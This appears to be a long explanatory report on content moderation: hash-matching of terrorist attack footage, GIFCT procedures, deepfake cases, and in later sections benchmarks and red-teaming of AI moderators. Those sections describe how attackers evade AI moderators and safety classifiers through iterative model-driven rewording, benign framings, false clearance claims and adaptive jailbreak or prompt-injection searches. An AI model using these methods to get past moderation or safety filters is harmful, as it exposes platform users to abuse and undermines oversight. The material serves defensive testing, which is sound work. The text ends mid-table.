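A verified-access programme checks people before they make sensitive requests, so the company has time to examine documents and contact an employer. It can also restrict approval to certain kinds of work. Suppose 1,000 people say they are security testers and ten are lying. If the company believes everyone, it helps ten attackers. It could avoid that by refusing everyone, but it would then fail 990 honest testers. If vetting admits 800 of the honest testers and one attacker, the other 190 honest testers and nine attackers get limited answers.

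Whether the company can accept letting that one attacker through depends on what he could do with the model. The risk may be tolerable for help with common software flaws, but much less so for help with attacking a power grid. The company should also keep monitoring verified users, because an attacker could take over an honest tester's account. If it detects abuse, it can withdraw access, and the attacker would have to pass the vetting again.

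Experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops said that chatbots refuse to help some child safety workers. These workers would be good candidates for verified access, since many work for established organisations that could vouch for them. Independent researchers and volunteers would find it harder to qualify, so a programme should also accept other evidence, such as published work or a reference from someone it has already verified.

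## Altered images and video: what incident reports show

Judging a claimed purpose takes time, so a platform can't judge every copy when thousands of people upload the same video. It judges the video once and uses hash-matching software to detect the copies. To get a banned video past the software, someone has to alter it until it no longer matches.

Most public evidence about altered images and video comes from a few terrorist attacks that the attackers filmed. Companies, a regulator and campaign groups wrote accounts afterwards, some with times to the minute. These accounts help establish the order of events and where companies failed to pass information on. They can't show how often altered media gets past moderation on an ordinary day, because nobody investigates videos that go unnoticed.

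### How a fingerprint matches a copy

The software reduces a file to a hash, a short string of numbers. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar as long as the picture looks similar. The shared list run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) accepts both kinds, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database*.

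Simple perceptual hashing software shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 grey squares, then writes a string with 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their strings differ and reports a match if the count is no higher than a threshold. Real systems use more elaborate features, and for video they may fingerprint many frames or the soundtrack.

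Suppose the film forum has stored the hash of a leaked still of a ship at sunset. It then receives four pictures, with these invented distances from the stored hash.

| Picture | Squares that differ | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller copy of the still | 2 | Match | Match |
| Copy with a caption added | 4 | Match | Match |
| Phone photograph of a screen showing the still | 11 | Missed | Match |
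| Someone's holiday picture of another ship | 10 | No match | False match |

The looser threshold catches the phone photograph but also removes the holiday picture. No threshold gets all four right, because the holiday picture is closer to the stored still than the phone photograph is.

False matches add up on a large service. If one unrelated picture in 100,000 falls within the looser threshold, a platform receiving 50 million pictures a day will get 500 false matches daily. That may be acceptable if a person checks each match, but it is much less acceptable if the software removes the picture and gives the user a strike.

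Alternatively, the forum can keep the strict threshold and add the phone photograph's own hash to the list. Later copies of that photograph will match, but someone has to find the first one.

Neither approach helps with a picture that nobody has reviewed. Footage of an ongoing attack is not on any hash list, and neither is an image that an AI model generated a minute ago. Kelley and colleagues note that matching has suited child abuse material because a few hundred thousand known images circulated repeatedly. In 2023, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received a million reports in one day for the first time because of a single viral meme. It could manage them only because software grouped the copies. A million different generated images would be much harder to group.

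### Christchurch: 1.5 million copies in a day

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. According to the company's fullest account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and drew fewer than 200 views. Nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended.

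Facebook prioritized reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about recently live videos only if the user reported a suicide. This user chose another category, so the report went through other procedures.

New Zealand police told ABC News that they received the first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29, according to Good Morning America. The broadcast almost certainly started before the emergency call, so the user's report arrived by about 2:10 at the latest. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, at least 19 minutes after the user reported it.

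Facebook's classifiers had missed the video too. Rosen explains that they needed thousands of training examples, but such attacks are rare. Livestreamed video games also look similar to real attacks, and if the classifiers had flagged thousands of them, reviewers could have missed the real one. Today's models need far fewer examples, but a platform still has to decide how many false alarms its reviewers can handle.

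By the time Facebook learned of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had already linked to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared, so it stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone saw them. Recall can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out copies that Facebook never found. Rosen reports about 4,000 views for the original video but gives no figure for the 300,000 copies, which probably had a far larger audience.

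The copies came in more than 800 visually distinct versions. A core group kept re-editing the video to evade detection. Many others altered it unintentionally, for example by filming a television or recording their screen, and some of them wanted to condemn the attack. Altered footage, like respelled words, is therefore weak evidence of intent.

Facebook banned every version of the video, including excerpts in news reports and in posts that condemned the killing. This made matching much easier because its software could remove copies without judging why someone had posted them, but the ban also removed some posts that the usual exemptions would have protected.

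The 1.5 million copies came in about 800 versions, an average of nearly 1,900 copies per version, so finding one new version could block many uploads. Sonderby (2019) says in *Update on New Zealand* that screen recordings were among the harder versions to detect. Facebook turned to experimental software that matched the soundtrack, which could identify a copy even when the picture had changed too much for visual matching. Neither account gives the number of copies this caught.

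Facebook later put its total at 4.5 million pieces of content related to the Christchurch attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. People have also kept changing the material. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist groups in the United States, found that most early copies of attack footage were direct copies, while some later versions mixed the sound into music. Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, found a neo-Nazi account on X that shared in 2025 and 2026 Christchurch footage restyled as a video game. A moderator trained to ignore games could easily dismiss this footage.

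### Buffalo and San Diego

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mainly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. The stream lasted less than two minutes and had at most 28 viewers, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. But millions of people saw copies on other services.

The footage of the San Diego attack on 18 May 2026 came from a more private channel. Two gunmen killed three people at the city's Islamic Center while on a video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* uses screen recordings to reconstruct what followed. One viewer apparently pointed a second phone at the call so that someone on Discord could watch, and that person recorded it. A third person urged them to have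 someone call the police, but it isn't clear whether anyone did. The recording later spread, including to sites that collect violent footage. Discord said it had found no evidence that the livestream originated on its service, which is consistent with the stream having started on Signal. Euronews' *US teen charged with aiding San Diego mosque shooters share livestream* (2026) reports that by September, US authorities had charged a teenager with helping the attackers share the livestream and a manifesto.

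| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 | San Diego, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shown on | Facebook Live | Twitch | A Signal video call |
| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | 28 viewers at most | At least three people |
| End of the broadcast | After 17 minutes, before any report | Within two minutes of the attack starting | After both attackers had died |
| Shared industry response | Improvised | Formal, same day | Formal, next day |
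| Distinct versions shared between companies | More than 800 videos | About 130 videos and 740 images | About 110 items |

Platforms' responses improved most clearly between the Christchurch and Buffalo attacks. In Buffalo, Twitch stopped the stream quickly, and companies had an agreed procedure for sharing hashes. Ofcom credits such joint efforts with a notable reduction in the spread of attack footage. But few people needed to watch live for the footage to spread, since one viewer's recording was enough.

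The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, checked the platforms itself. Its *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* reports that some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours and that clips were still on Twitter after more than 24 hours. The links suggest that coordination failed. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) acknowledges that members could share hashes of the video but not yet hashes of the web addresses where non-members hosted it, a feature GIFCT had announced the year before. A member could therefore block the file while its users posted links to copies elsewhere.

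The count fell from 870 items after Buffalo to about 110 after San Diego, even though GIFCT (2026) counted for about 46 hours after San Diego and only 26 after Buffalo. Some of the drop may reflect further progress, but the count would also fall if fewer people tried to spread the video or if companies missed more of the altered versions. X had also left GIFCT in 2025, so versions found only on X may not have reached the list. GIFCT warned after Buffalo that its count of distinct items did not measure how often people had uploaded the footage or how many had seen it.

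The San Diego case also shows the limits of moderation on public platforms. Signal can't watch calls because they are encrypted, and other platforms had nothing to match until someone posted the recording. The viewers were best placed to raise the alarm. For services where strangers can watch a stream, Ofcom has proposed that platforms make it obvious when a user reports a risk of imminent physical harm, and keep human moderators available at all times. These measures would have addressed Facebook's problem in 2019, when it put an urgent report through the wrong procedure.

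### A shared list and a shared alarm

By the end of 2025, the GIFCT database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files. An item has about six hashes on average because copies that look the same to a person can produce different hashes.

When a GIFCT member company finds terrorist material, it can hash the file, label it and add the hash to the shared list. Other members compare their uploads with the list. In the process GIFCT describes, a company that finds a match sends it to a human reviewer, who applies that company's own rules, rather than removing the file automatically. Facebook was less cautious after the Christchurch attack, when it automatically removed videos that looked similar to the original.

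A platform can be a GIFCT member without using its database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, including TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which had joined that year. GIFCT names 23 services that are connected to the database or in the process of connecting, and none of those three is among them. Links also remain a gap, since the published breakdown of the database includes no web addresses. GIFCT's plans for 2026, four years after the Buffalo shooting, included discussing how to share them.

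Members created the alarm, a separate procedure, in response to the Christchurch attack. GIFCT has since reorganised it into three types of activation (GIFCT, 2025). The counts below come from GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*.

| Activation | When GIFCT uses it | January to 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice made footage or other content of the attack | 7 |
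| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker was active online but made no media as part of the attack | 6 |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | 8 |

The total of 21 already exceeds the 14 activations in all of 2025. This doesn't prove that attacks are becoming more common, because GIFCT widened the procedure's scope in September 2025.

Only the first type lets members add hashes of the attacker's footage, and GIFCT's Operating Board has to approve it. Requiring approval prevents companies from flooding the list after every violent event, but it may take time. GIFCT activated the procedure for San Diego at 11:18 a.m. the day after the attack. Its statement doesn't include when members first found the recording, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was slow or the video surfaced late.

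The procedure also depends on who filmed the violence. When a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in Orem, Utah, in September 2025, bystanders recorded it from several angles. GIFCT issued an Incident Advisory, which doesn't allow new footage to be added to the shared list. Semafor found that platforms were still struggling with the volume nearly two days later, and that many clips had no warning label. One video on X drew more than 2.4 million views before it was removed. Bystander footage can be legitimate news, so companies disagree about it more than about an attacker's own video, and a shared list would do little to settle that disagreement.

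The public record over-represents attacks that became famous. GIFCT and its members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents in 2025, most of which never led to an activation. Even among attacks with their own label in the database, the number of hashes ranges from three for a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, to 119,764 for a killing in Udaipur, India. A team that prepared only for another Christchurch would be planning around an unusual case.

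### Mistakes that users can't see

A mistaken entry on a shared list can cause wrongful removals at several companies at once. The affected user may not know the list was involved and can't look up the entry, because only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement have access. Restricting access is useful because people who could test files against the list would find it easier to evade, but it also leaves nearly all the checking to the companies that built the list.

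Members don't appear to recheck hashes much. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback from members. Members agreed with the entry in the vast majority of that feedback, but they chose which hashes to comment on, so the result is weak evidence about the other 98%. Rechecking also becomes harder with time, because a hash can't be turned back into a picture and privacy law may require a company to delete the original.

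The labels add to the risk because about 70% of all the hashes are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, a judgement that often depends on context. Facebook's reviewers treated a newspaper's report about the Taliban as praise, and a similar mistake on the shared list could affect other platforms. Even a correct entry will match when a journalist or critic reposts the clip. A human or AI moderator therefore needs to see the whole post as well as the matching file.

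A working group examined these problems with START, a research consortium on terrorism, and recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement the recommendations during 2025. Publishing the results of an audit would also be useful. Outside auditors, bound to confidentiality, could examine 1,000 randomly chosen entries for which a company still has the file. If ten were wrong, that would suggest around 24,000 mistakes in the full list, assuming that entries without a surviving file are no more likely to be wrong.

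The list of child abuse images kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, shows that closer checking is possible at scale. The charity added 317,101 images and videos in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A person grades every one and a separate team checks the grading, according to its *All-time hash data*. However, its assessors face an easier question, because context rarely makes such an image acceptable.

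### Deepfakes that users had already reported

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, usually made with AI. A new deepfake doesn't match any stored hash, so platforms depend on classifiers and on people who recognise it as fake. On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board decided two cases in which Meta had left deepfakes up.

In one case, a Facebook user posted a video in which a local councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed when it stayed up. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, no human reviewed the reports or the appeals. Meta examined the video only after the Board raised the case.

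Meta then decided that the video broke no rule and didn't need an AI label, so faster review probably wouldn't have removed it. The Board's majority thought the video should come down as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought its target was the politician's supposed views. The majority also found Meta's labelling rules inadequate and said the video should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label if it had not been hateful.

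In the other case, someone altered a news interview with a young women's health campaigner to show her claiming to hold a government health post and giving diet advice while eating junk food. Meta's rule on manipulated images didn't cover invented conduct, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), so the company left the video up until the Board overruled it. Because the gap was in the policy, a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't have changed Meta's decision.

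In another case, the delay came after detection. An Instagram user posted a sexualised video in September 2025, and Meta's software identified the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread. The Oversight Board found that the post was not given priority for human review. Better detection would have achieved little without a better way of ordering the review queue.

The Board wants Meta to prioritize reported AI content, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. This would help, but people post a great deal of harmless AI content, and a user can call any video fake. A report from the person in the video deserves more weight. The councillor knew she hadn't said those words, and Meta could have confirmed her identity in minutes. An AI moderator could also read every report before anyone ranks the queue, so that even unpopular posts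 get an initial review.

### Reading picture, words and sound together

The Board noticed that the councillor's voice didn't quite match the movement of her face. A model can detect that mismatch only if it examines the sound and the picture together. It must also combine different kinds of input to catch a caption that disguises a word the narrator says aloud, or to understand the Polish post whose meaning depended on both a flag and a pun. Multimodal models can take in sound, images and text at once, but an ordinary accuracy score may not show whether they combine them.

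The film forum might test a model with two pictures and two captions. One picture shows the film's hero, and the other shows the local cinema's doorman, who is about to retire. Only one of the four picture-caption pairs is a spoiler.

| | "The last time we see him" | "The first time we see him" |
|---|---|---|
| The hero | Spoiler | Harmless |
| The doorman | Harmless | Harmless |

A model that reads only the captions will flag both posts in the first column and get three out of four right. A model that looks only at the pictures will flag both posts about the hero and also get three right. A model that flags nothing will get three right too. A test should therefore give credit only when the model gets all four right.

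Adding two soundtracks would make eight combinations. A moderation team could build such sets from past incidents, for example by pairing a restyled picture of an attack with the attack's own sound in one clip and with the sound of an ordinary game in another. The model should flag the first clip. It should judge the second under the rules on violent games, unless it recognises the attack in the picture, in which case it should flag that clip too.

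## Staged attacks on AI moderators: benchmarks and red teams

The film forum's eight combinations of picture, caption and sound would make a fixed test. Every moderator would get the same clips, so the forum could compare models and check whether an update had made one worse. But the test would leave out how a member who enjoys spoiling films would notice which clips were removed and change the next one.

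### From fixed tests to paid attackers

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a fixed test for locating a hate speech classifier's weaknesses. They drew on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups to list 29 things a classifier should be able to handle, then wrote test cases for each. Scoring each of the 29 separately revealed critical weaknesses, including in two popular commercial models, that a single accuracy score could have hidden.

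Dynabench, a research platform from the same period, had people try to fool the current model. Researchers could then use the successful examples to train and test the next one. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) calls this way of collecting data costly and points out that classifiers trained on known kinds of attack remain vulnerable to new ones. Both projects are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are obsolete and newer models may have seen the published examples in training.

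Today's tests differ in what the attacker knows, what he may try and what he gets for succeeding.

| Test | What the attacker knows | What he may try | What he is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Nothing about this moderator | One prepared attempt per item | Nothing, since the attempts never change |
| Adaptive test | The response to each attempt, sometimes with reasons or scores | A set number of revisions | A higher score under the designers' formula |
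| Expert red team | Often the policy and the design of the whole system | Anything within agreed limits | Finding problems that the company should repair |
| Automated red team | Whatever access the company gives the program | Thousands of attempts, mostly of kinds its designers foresaw | A score, often from another model |
| Bounty programme | What any user can see, plus what the company discloses | Anything the programme's rules allow | Money, if the finding meets the published terms |

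These categories overlap. A program can run an adaptive test, for example, and experts often use programs.

How well a defence appears to work can depend heavily on how it is tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Some guard against jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model breaks its rules, and others against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and kept revising them, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

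The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break these defences at all. Their results show that the original tests were too weak, but don't predict how often an ordinary user would succeed.

### EvoHarmBench: twelve rounds of revision

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive test of platform moderation. The team, based mainly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 5,002 disguised posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had escaped moderation until users reported it. Five professional moderators recorded what the posts really meant and how the writers had disguised them. The posts covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures users elsewhere.

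Software sorted the posts into 229 clusters, each containing between 5 and 25 posts with a similar meaning and disguise. The researchers attacked each cluster as a whole, so as to find disguises that an evader could reuse. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did all the attacker's work. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacking model rewrites every post in the cluster according to its current strategy.
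2. The moderator passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. The attacking model compares each rewrite with the original and scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. It studies the reasons and scores, then proposes a new strategy. The program keeps the new strategy only if it does better on the same posts.

A rewrite counts as a success only if it passes the moderator and scores at least 0.5 for meaning. Suppose the film forum tests four rewritten spoilers and three pass, but one of the three has become gibberish. The success rate is then two out of four, or 50%. Without the meaning requirement, an attacker could get a perfect score by deleting everything harmful.

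The researchers tested seven leading models of early 2026. For each model, the table shows the share of original posts it missed and the attacker's success rate after twelve rounds.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Attack success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
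| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Every post in the collection had already got past a moderator, so even the rates in the first column are higher than a platform should expect across all violations. The increase between the columns is more important. Success rose fastest in the early rounds and then levelled off. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, at 62.5% on average, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%.

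The moderators' instructions may have contributed to these figures. Jian and colleagues told the moderators to let doubtful posts through to avoid bothering ordinary users. The instructions were the same in both columns, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. But the advertising rule, for example, banned identifiable contact details and allowed vague invitations to get in touch. A rewrite vague enough to comply could still count as a success, because the advertiser's intention remained recognisable.

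Smaller models did worse. The attacker's success rate averaged 91.2% across three of them, each tested before and after extra training on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled as harmful or harmless. The training lowered the rate from 92.2% to 89.1% on one model, but the rate rose slightly on the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. Training on ordinary moderation data apparently does little to help a small model resist an attacker who keeps rewording a post.

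Training on attacks may work better. *IH-Challenge* (2026) introduces training tasks meant to teach models which instructions take priority. Paid attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini but on 11.7% against a more robust version, even though they made more attempts per task against the second. The attackers' tasks came from the same collection as the training material, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of attack.

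### How much of the 80% to believe

EvoHarmBench's appendices show that the evasion rate depends strongly on which model rewrites the posts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, DeepSeek's rewrites succeeded 73.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B's succeeded 39.9% of the time, hardly better than the 37.1% for unmodified posts. GPT-5.5's rate was only 12.3%, because it usually refused, gave a warning or wrote something that complied with the rules. A platform that tests its moderator with a reluctant or weak attacker could easily conclude that the moderator is safe when it isn't.

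The disguises also worked on moderators the attacker had not practised on. Rewrites developed against one of GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini succeeded against another of the three between 48.7% and 55.4% of the time. Adding a second moderator would therefore help only partly. In a sample of 1,000 rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, 76.6% succeeded against GPT-5.5 itself and 50.3% against Claude. If a platform removed everything that either model flagged, between 27% and 50% of these rewrites would still get through, depending on how many misses the two models share. The platform would also remove more harmless posts.

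People checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 356 of the 438 that had passed a moderator to be still harmful. These included 228 of the 272 that the attacking model had counted as successes and 128 of the 166 that it had rejected as no longer recognisable. Jian and colleagues therefore call their success rate a conservative lower bound, but this doesn't quite follow, because people also rejected 44 of the counted successes. If the same error rates apply to the seven leading models, the true average is between about 67% and 83%, far above the 38% for the original posts.

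The benchmark has larger gaps. All the text is Chinese, and some of the disguises exploit features of Chinese writing. It contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The attacker also read the moderator's reasons, which platforms rarely give in such detail, and never lost an account. Twelve rounds on a cluster of 25 posts means about 300 submissions, which would be much harder to make on a platform that closed accounts after a few blocked tries.

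### Different moderators under the same attack

EvoHarmBench tested only language models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared language models with purpose-built classifiers. The study included five models from the GPT and GLM families, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, and a new product called Jev. A developer gives Jev a set of questions, such as whether a message seeks help with a crime, and it returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

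The four researchers list affiliations with Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory. None is among the three founders of TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The paper has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest, but its findings would do little to promote Jev.

Li and colleagues first sent each system the same inputs again without any attack. The GPT and GLM models changed their decision on 5% to 9% of chatbot requests, and Jev changed its decision on 1%. If 5% of a language model's decisions change during an attack, the attack may therefore not be the cause.

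The table gives results for two of the four tasks, screening requests to a chatbot and detecting phishing emails. The attack columns count only cases the system had caught before the attack.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81–89% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 27% | 15% | 17% | 9–12% |
| Caught requests that passed with a benign framing | 9% | 56% | 54% | 15–28% |
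| Phishing emails caught | 62% | 64% | 61% | 77–81% |
| Caught emails that passed with a false clearance | 29% | 33% | 28% | 8–11% |
| Typical time per decision | 0.7 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 9–24 seconds |

In the third row, Jev looks much more robust than the GPT models, but the framing also reduced what the message asked for. A model that let the message through may have correctly judged that a harmless answer was possible. Li and colleagues didn't check how a chatbot would have replied, so they can't tell how many of these passes were mistakes.

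The phishing result is easier to interpret, since a dangerous email remains dangerous whatever assurances it contains. The attackers added false statements that an earlier check had cleared the email, and these misled Jev and the GPT models about equally. An AI moderator needs a reliable way to tell the platform's own records from text a user could have written.

Purpose-built classifiers were no safer. One benign framing made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught, the largest effect in the study, but a similar framing made Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag hidden instructions.

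Jev's 27% false alarm rate comes from harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, so it would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. But Jev flagged more of these requests than any of the language models did. A company that compared systems only on resistance to attack in the first task would choose Jev, and its false alarms might then annoy many users.

A stronger attacker also did far better against Jev. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used adaptive searches with up to 1,024 queries per question and reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions on moderation and other tasks, such as sorting support requests. In a sample of their attacks, a single attempt succeeded 13.1% of the time and a full search 43.2%. Li and colleagues had also tried an adaptive search, but it could only combine nine ready-made phrases and stopped after eight queries. It succeeded on 5 of 50 requests.

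The two studies also had different results for a common form of escalation, in which software acts on confident decisions and sends the rest to people. In Li and colleagues' test, the benign framing got seven requests past Jev, all with low confidence, so a reviewer would have seen them. Under Hu and colleagues' attacks, 23.5% of the decisions that a service would still automate at a confidence threshold of 0.8 were wrong. An evader who can test wording in advance can look for a version that the moderator gets confidently wrong. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of confident decisions.

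### How a moderation red team works

A benchmark score doesn't tell a company what to repair. Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how it works. Indicator has published a beginner's guide by the person who built Google's Content Adversarial Red Team. Both are mainly about AI products that generate content, but a team testing a platform's moderator could follow much the same path:

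1. Choose a harm, then work out how someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues prefer this to starting from a list of attacks, because it makes the findings more relevant to real risks. The film forum might choose spoilers that reach first-time viewers.
2. Decide whom to imitate. One tester might play a bored regular who knows the moderators' habits, and another a newcomer who gives away the ending by accident.
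3. Write a set of test posts, try them, and then explore whatever looks promising. Testers keep notes so that someone else can repeat what they did.
4. Sort the successes into types of failure. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends that people check the labels where a classifier is uncertain.
5. Concentrate on the most serious type and find out how far it extends. A moderator that misses one code word may miss all of them, or only those that nobody has explained to it.
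6. Report to the people who can repair it. At Microsoft, the red team only finds the problems, and the product team fixes them.
7. Attack the repaired system again.

In the last step, the team needs to try more than the original attack. Suppose the forum's red team gets spoilers past the moderator by using the code phrase "the picnic". The forum first bans the phrase, then later replaces the ban with a plot summary so that the moderator can work out what a strange phrase refers to.

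| | Before | Phrase banned | Plot summary added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test spoilers caught, of 40 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Spoilers with new code words caught, of 40 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 200 | 2 | 31 | 6 |

If the team repeated only its original attack, the ban would look perfect. The other two rows show that the ban stops nothing new and removes posts about real picnics. The summary is the better fix, although it catches four fewer of the original spoilers.

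Microsoft repeated this cycle of attack and repair while developing its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, and they don't expect the work ever to be complete. They aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

Testing on a live platform needs extra care because test posts can reach real people. Indicator advises testers to restrict who can see the posts or, if that's impossible, to delete them immediately. It also tells testers never to create illegal material. A team that wants to know whether a tool makes sexual deepfakes should test it with synthetic images or pictures of objects rather than photos of real people.

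### What people find and what programs find

Red-teaming by hand is slow and expensive, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that it doesn't scale. A program can try every known disguise in every language the platform supports and repeat the whole set after each update. To find a moderator that gives the wrong answer only occasionally, it can also send the same post a hundred times, which few people would have the patience to do.

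Evidence is mixed on whether manual or automated attacks work better. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, however, successful manual attackers were about five times faster. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and found that people could beat every defence, while automated methods were often slow and unreliable.

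Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the challenges, and their comparison probably overstates the advantage of programs. Someone who can automate an attack may be a better attacker anyway. More than half of the "automated" cases also included work by hand, so the result partly reflects how well people do with a program's help.

Software could also check the answers to these challenges. It often can't do this in moderation, because a disguise works only if readers still understand it. In EvoHarmBench's human check, the attacking model had counted as failures 128 rewrites that people could still recognise as harmful. An automated red team that made the same mistake would report that these disguises had failed and stop testing them.

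Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The researchers also rely on people to understand other cultures and to define kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet. A practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts must supply the first examples and principles when a program enters a new field. For coded language, those experts could be the regional specialists and outside groups who already help moderation teams interpret it.

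A sensible division of labour is for people to find new types of disguise and for programs to search for variations on them. People should then read a sample of the results, including attacks that supposedly failed. Automation can also spare testers some disturbing material. But *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws a parallel between red teaming and content moderation, and warns that automation shouldn't stop people from developing expertise. If programs do all the routine attacks, new testers will have little to practise on.

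### What bounties pay for

A bounty programme can bring in attackers a company would never think of hiring. They will look for whatever earns the reward, so the programme's terms largely determine what they find.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their experience and affiliation, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The terms favour one method that works on every question, though OpenAI may choose to give a smaller award for a single dangerous answer.

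OpenAI also has a public programme for reporting safety problems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the programme doesn't pay for content-policy bypasses that have no clear effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language. This keeps out many trivial reports. A platform that copied the rule might also turn away someone who had noticed a new coded slur, because the harm from one post is hard to demonstrate. It could instead pay for evidence that a group is using the slur and an explanation of what it means.

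A bounty can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic describes a bounty programme that tested filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a jailbreak that would work across all the programme's questions. The filters were very hard to beat, but they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, and few people would use a chatbot that refused so often.

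*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates a later version of the classifiers. It counts serious weaknesses per red-team query, because some campaigns involve many more queries than others, and separately measures refusals during the first week of real use. Platforms should measure both for every repair, because a list of successful attacks doesn't show how many harmless posts the moderator removes.

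Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Outsiders can conclude little from a company's statement that experts attacked its AI moderator unless they also know what the attackers knew, how long they tried, what counted as success and whether the company fixed the weaknesses they found.

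### A weakness is not a rate of abuse

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the attack success rate depends on what the researcher counts.

| Test | Success per attempt | Success per task or challenge |
|---|---|---|
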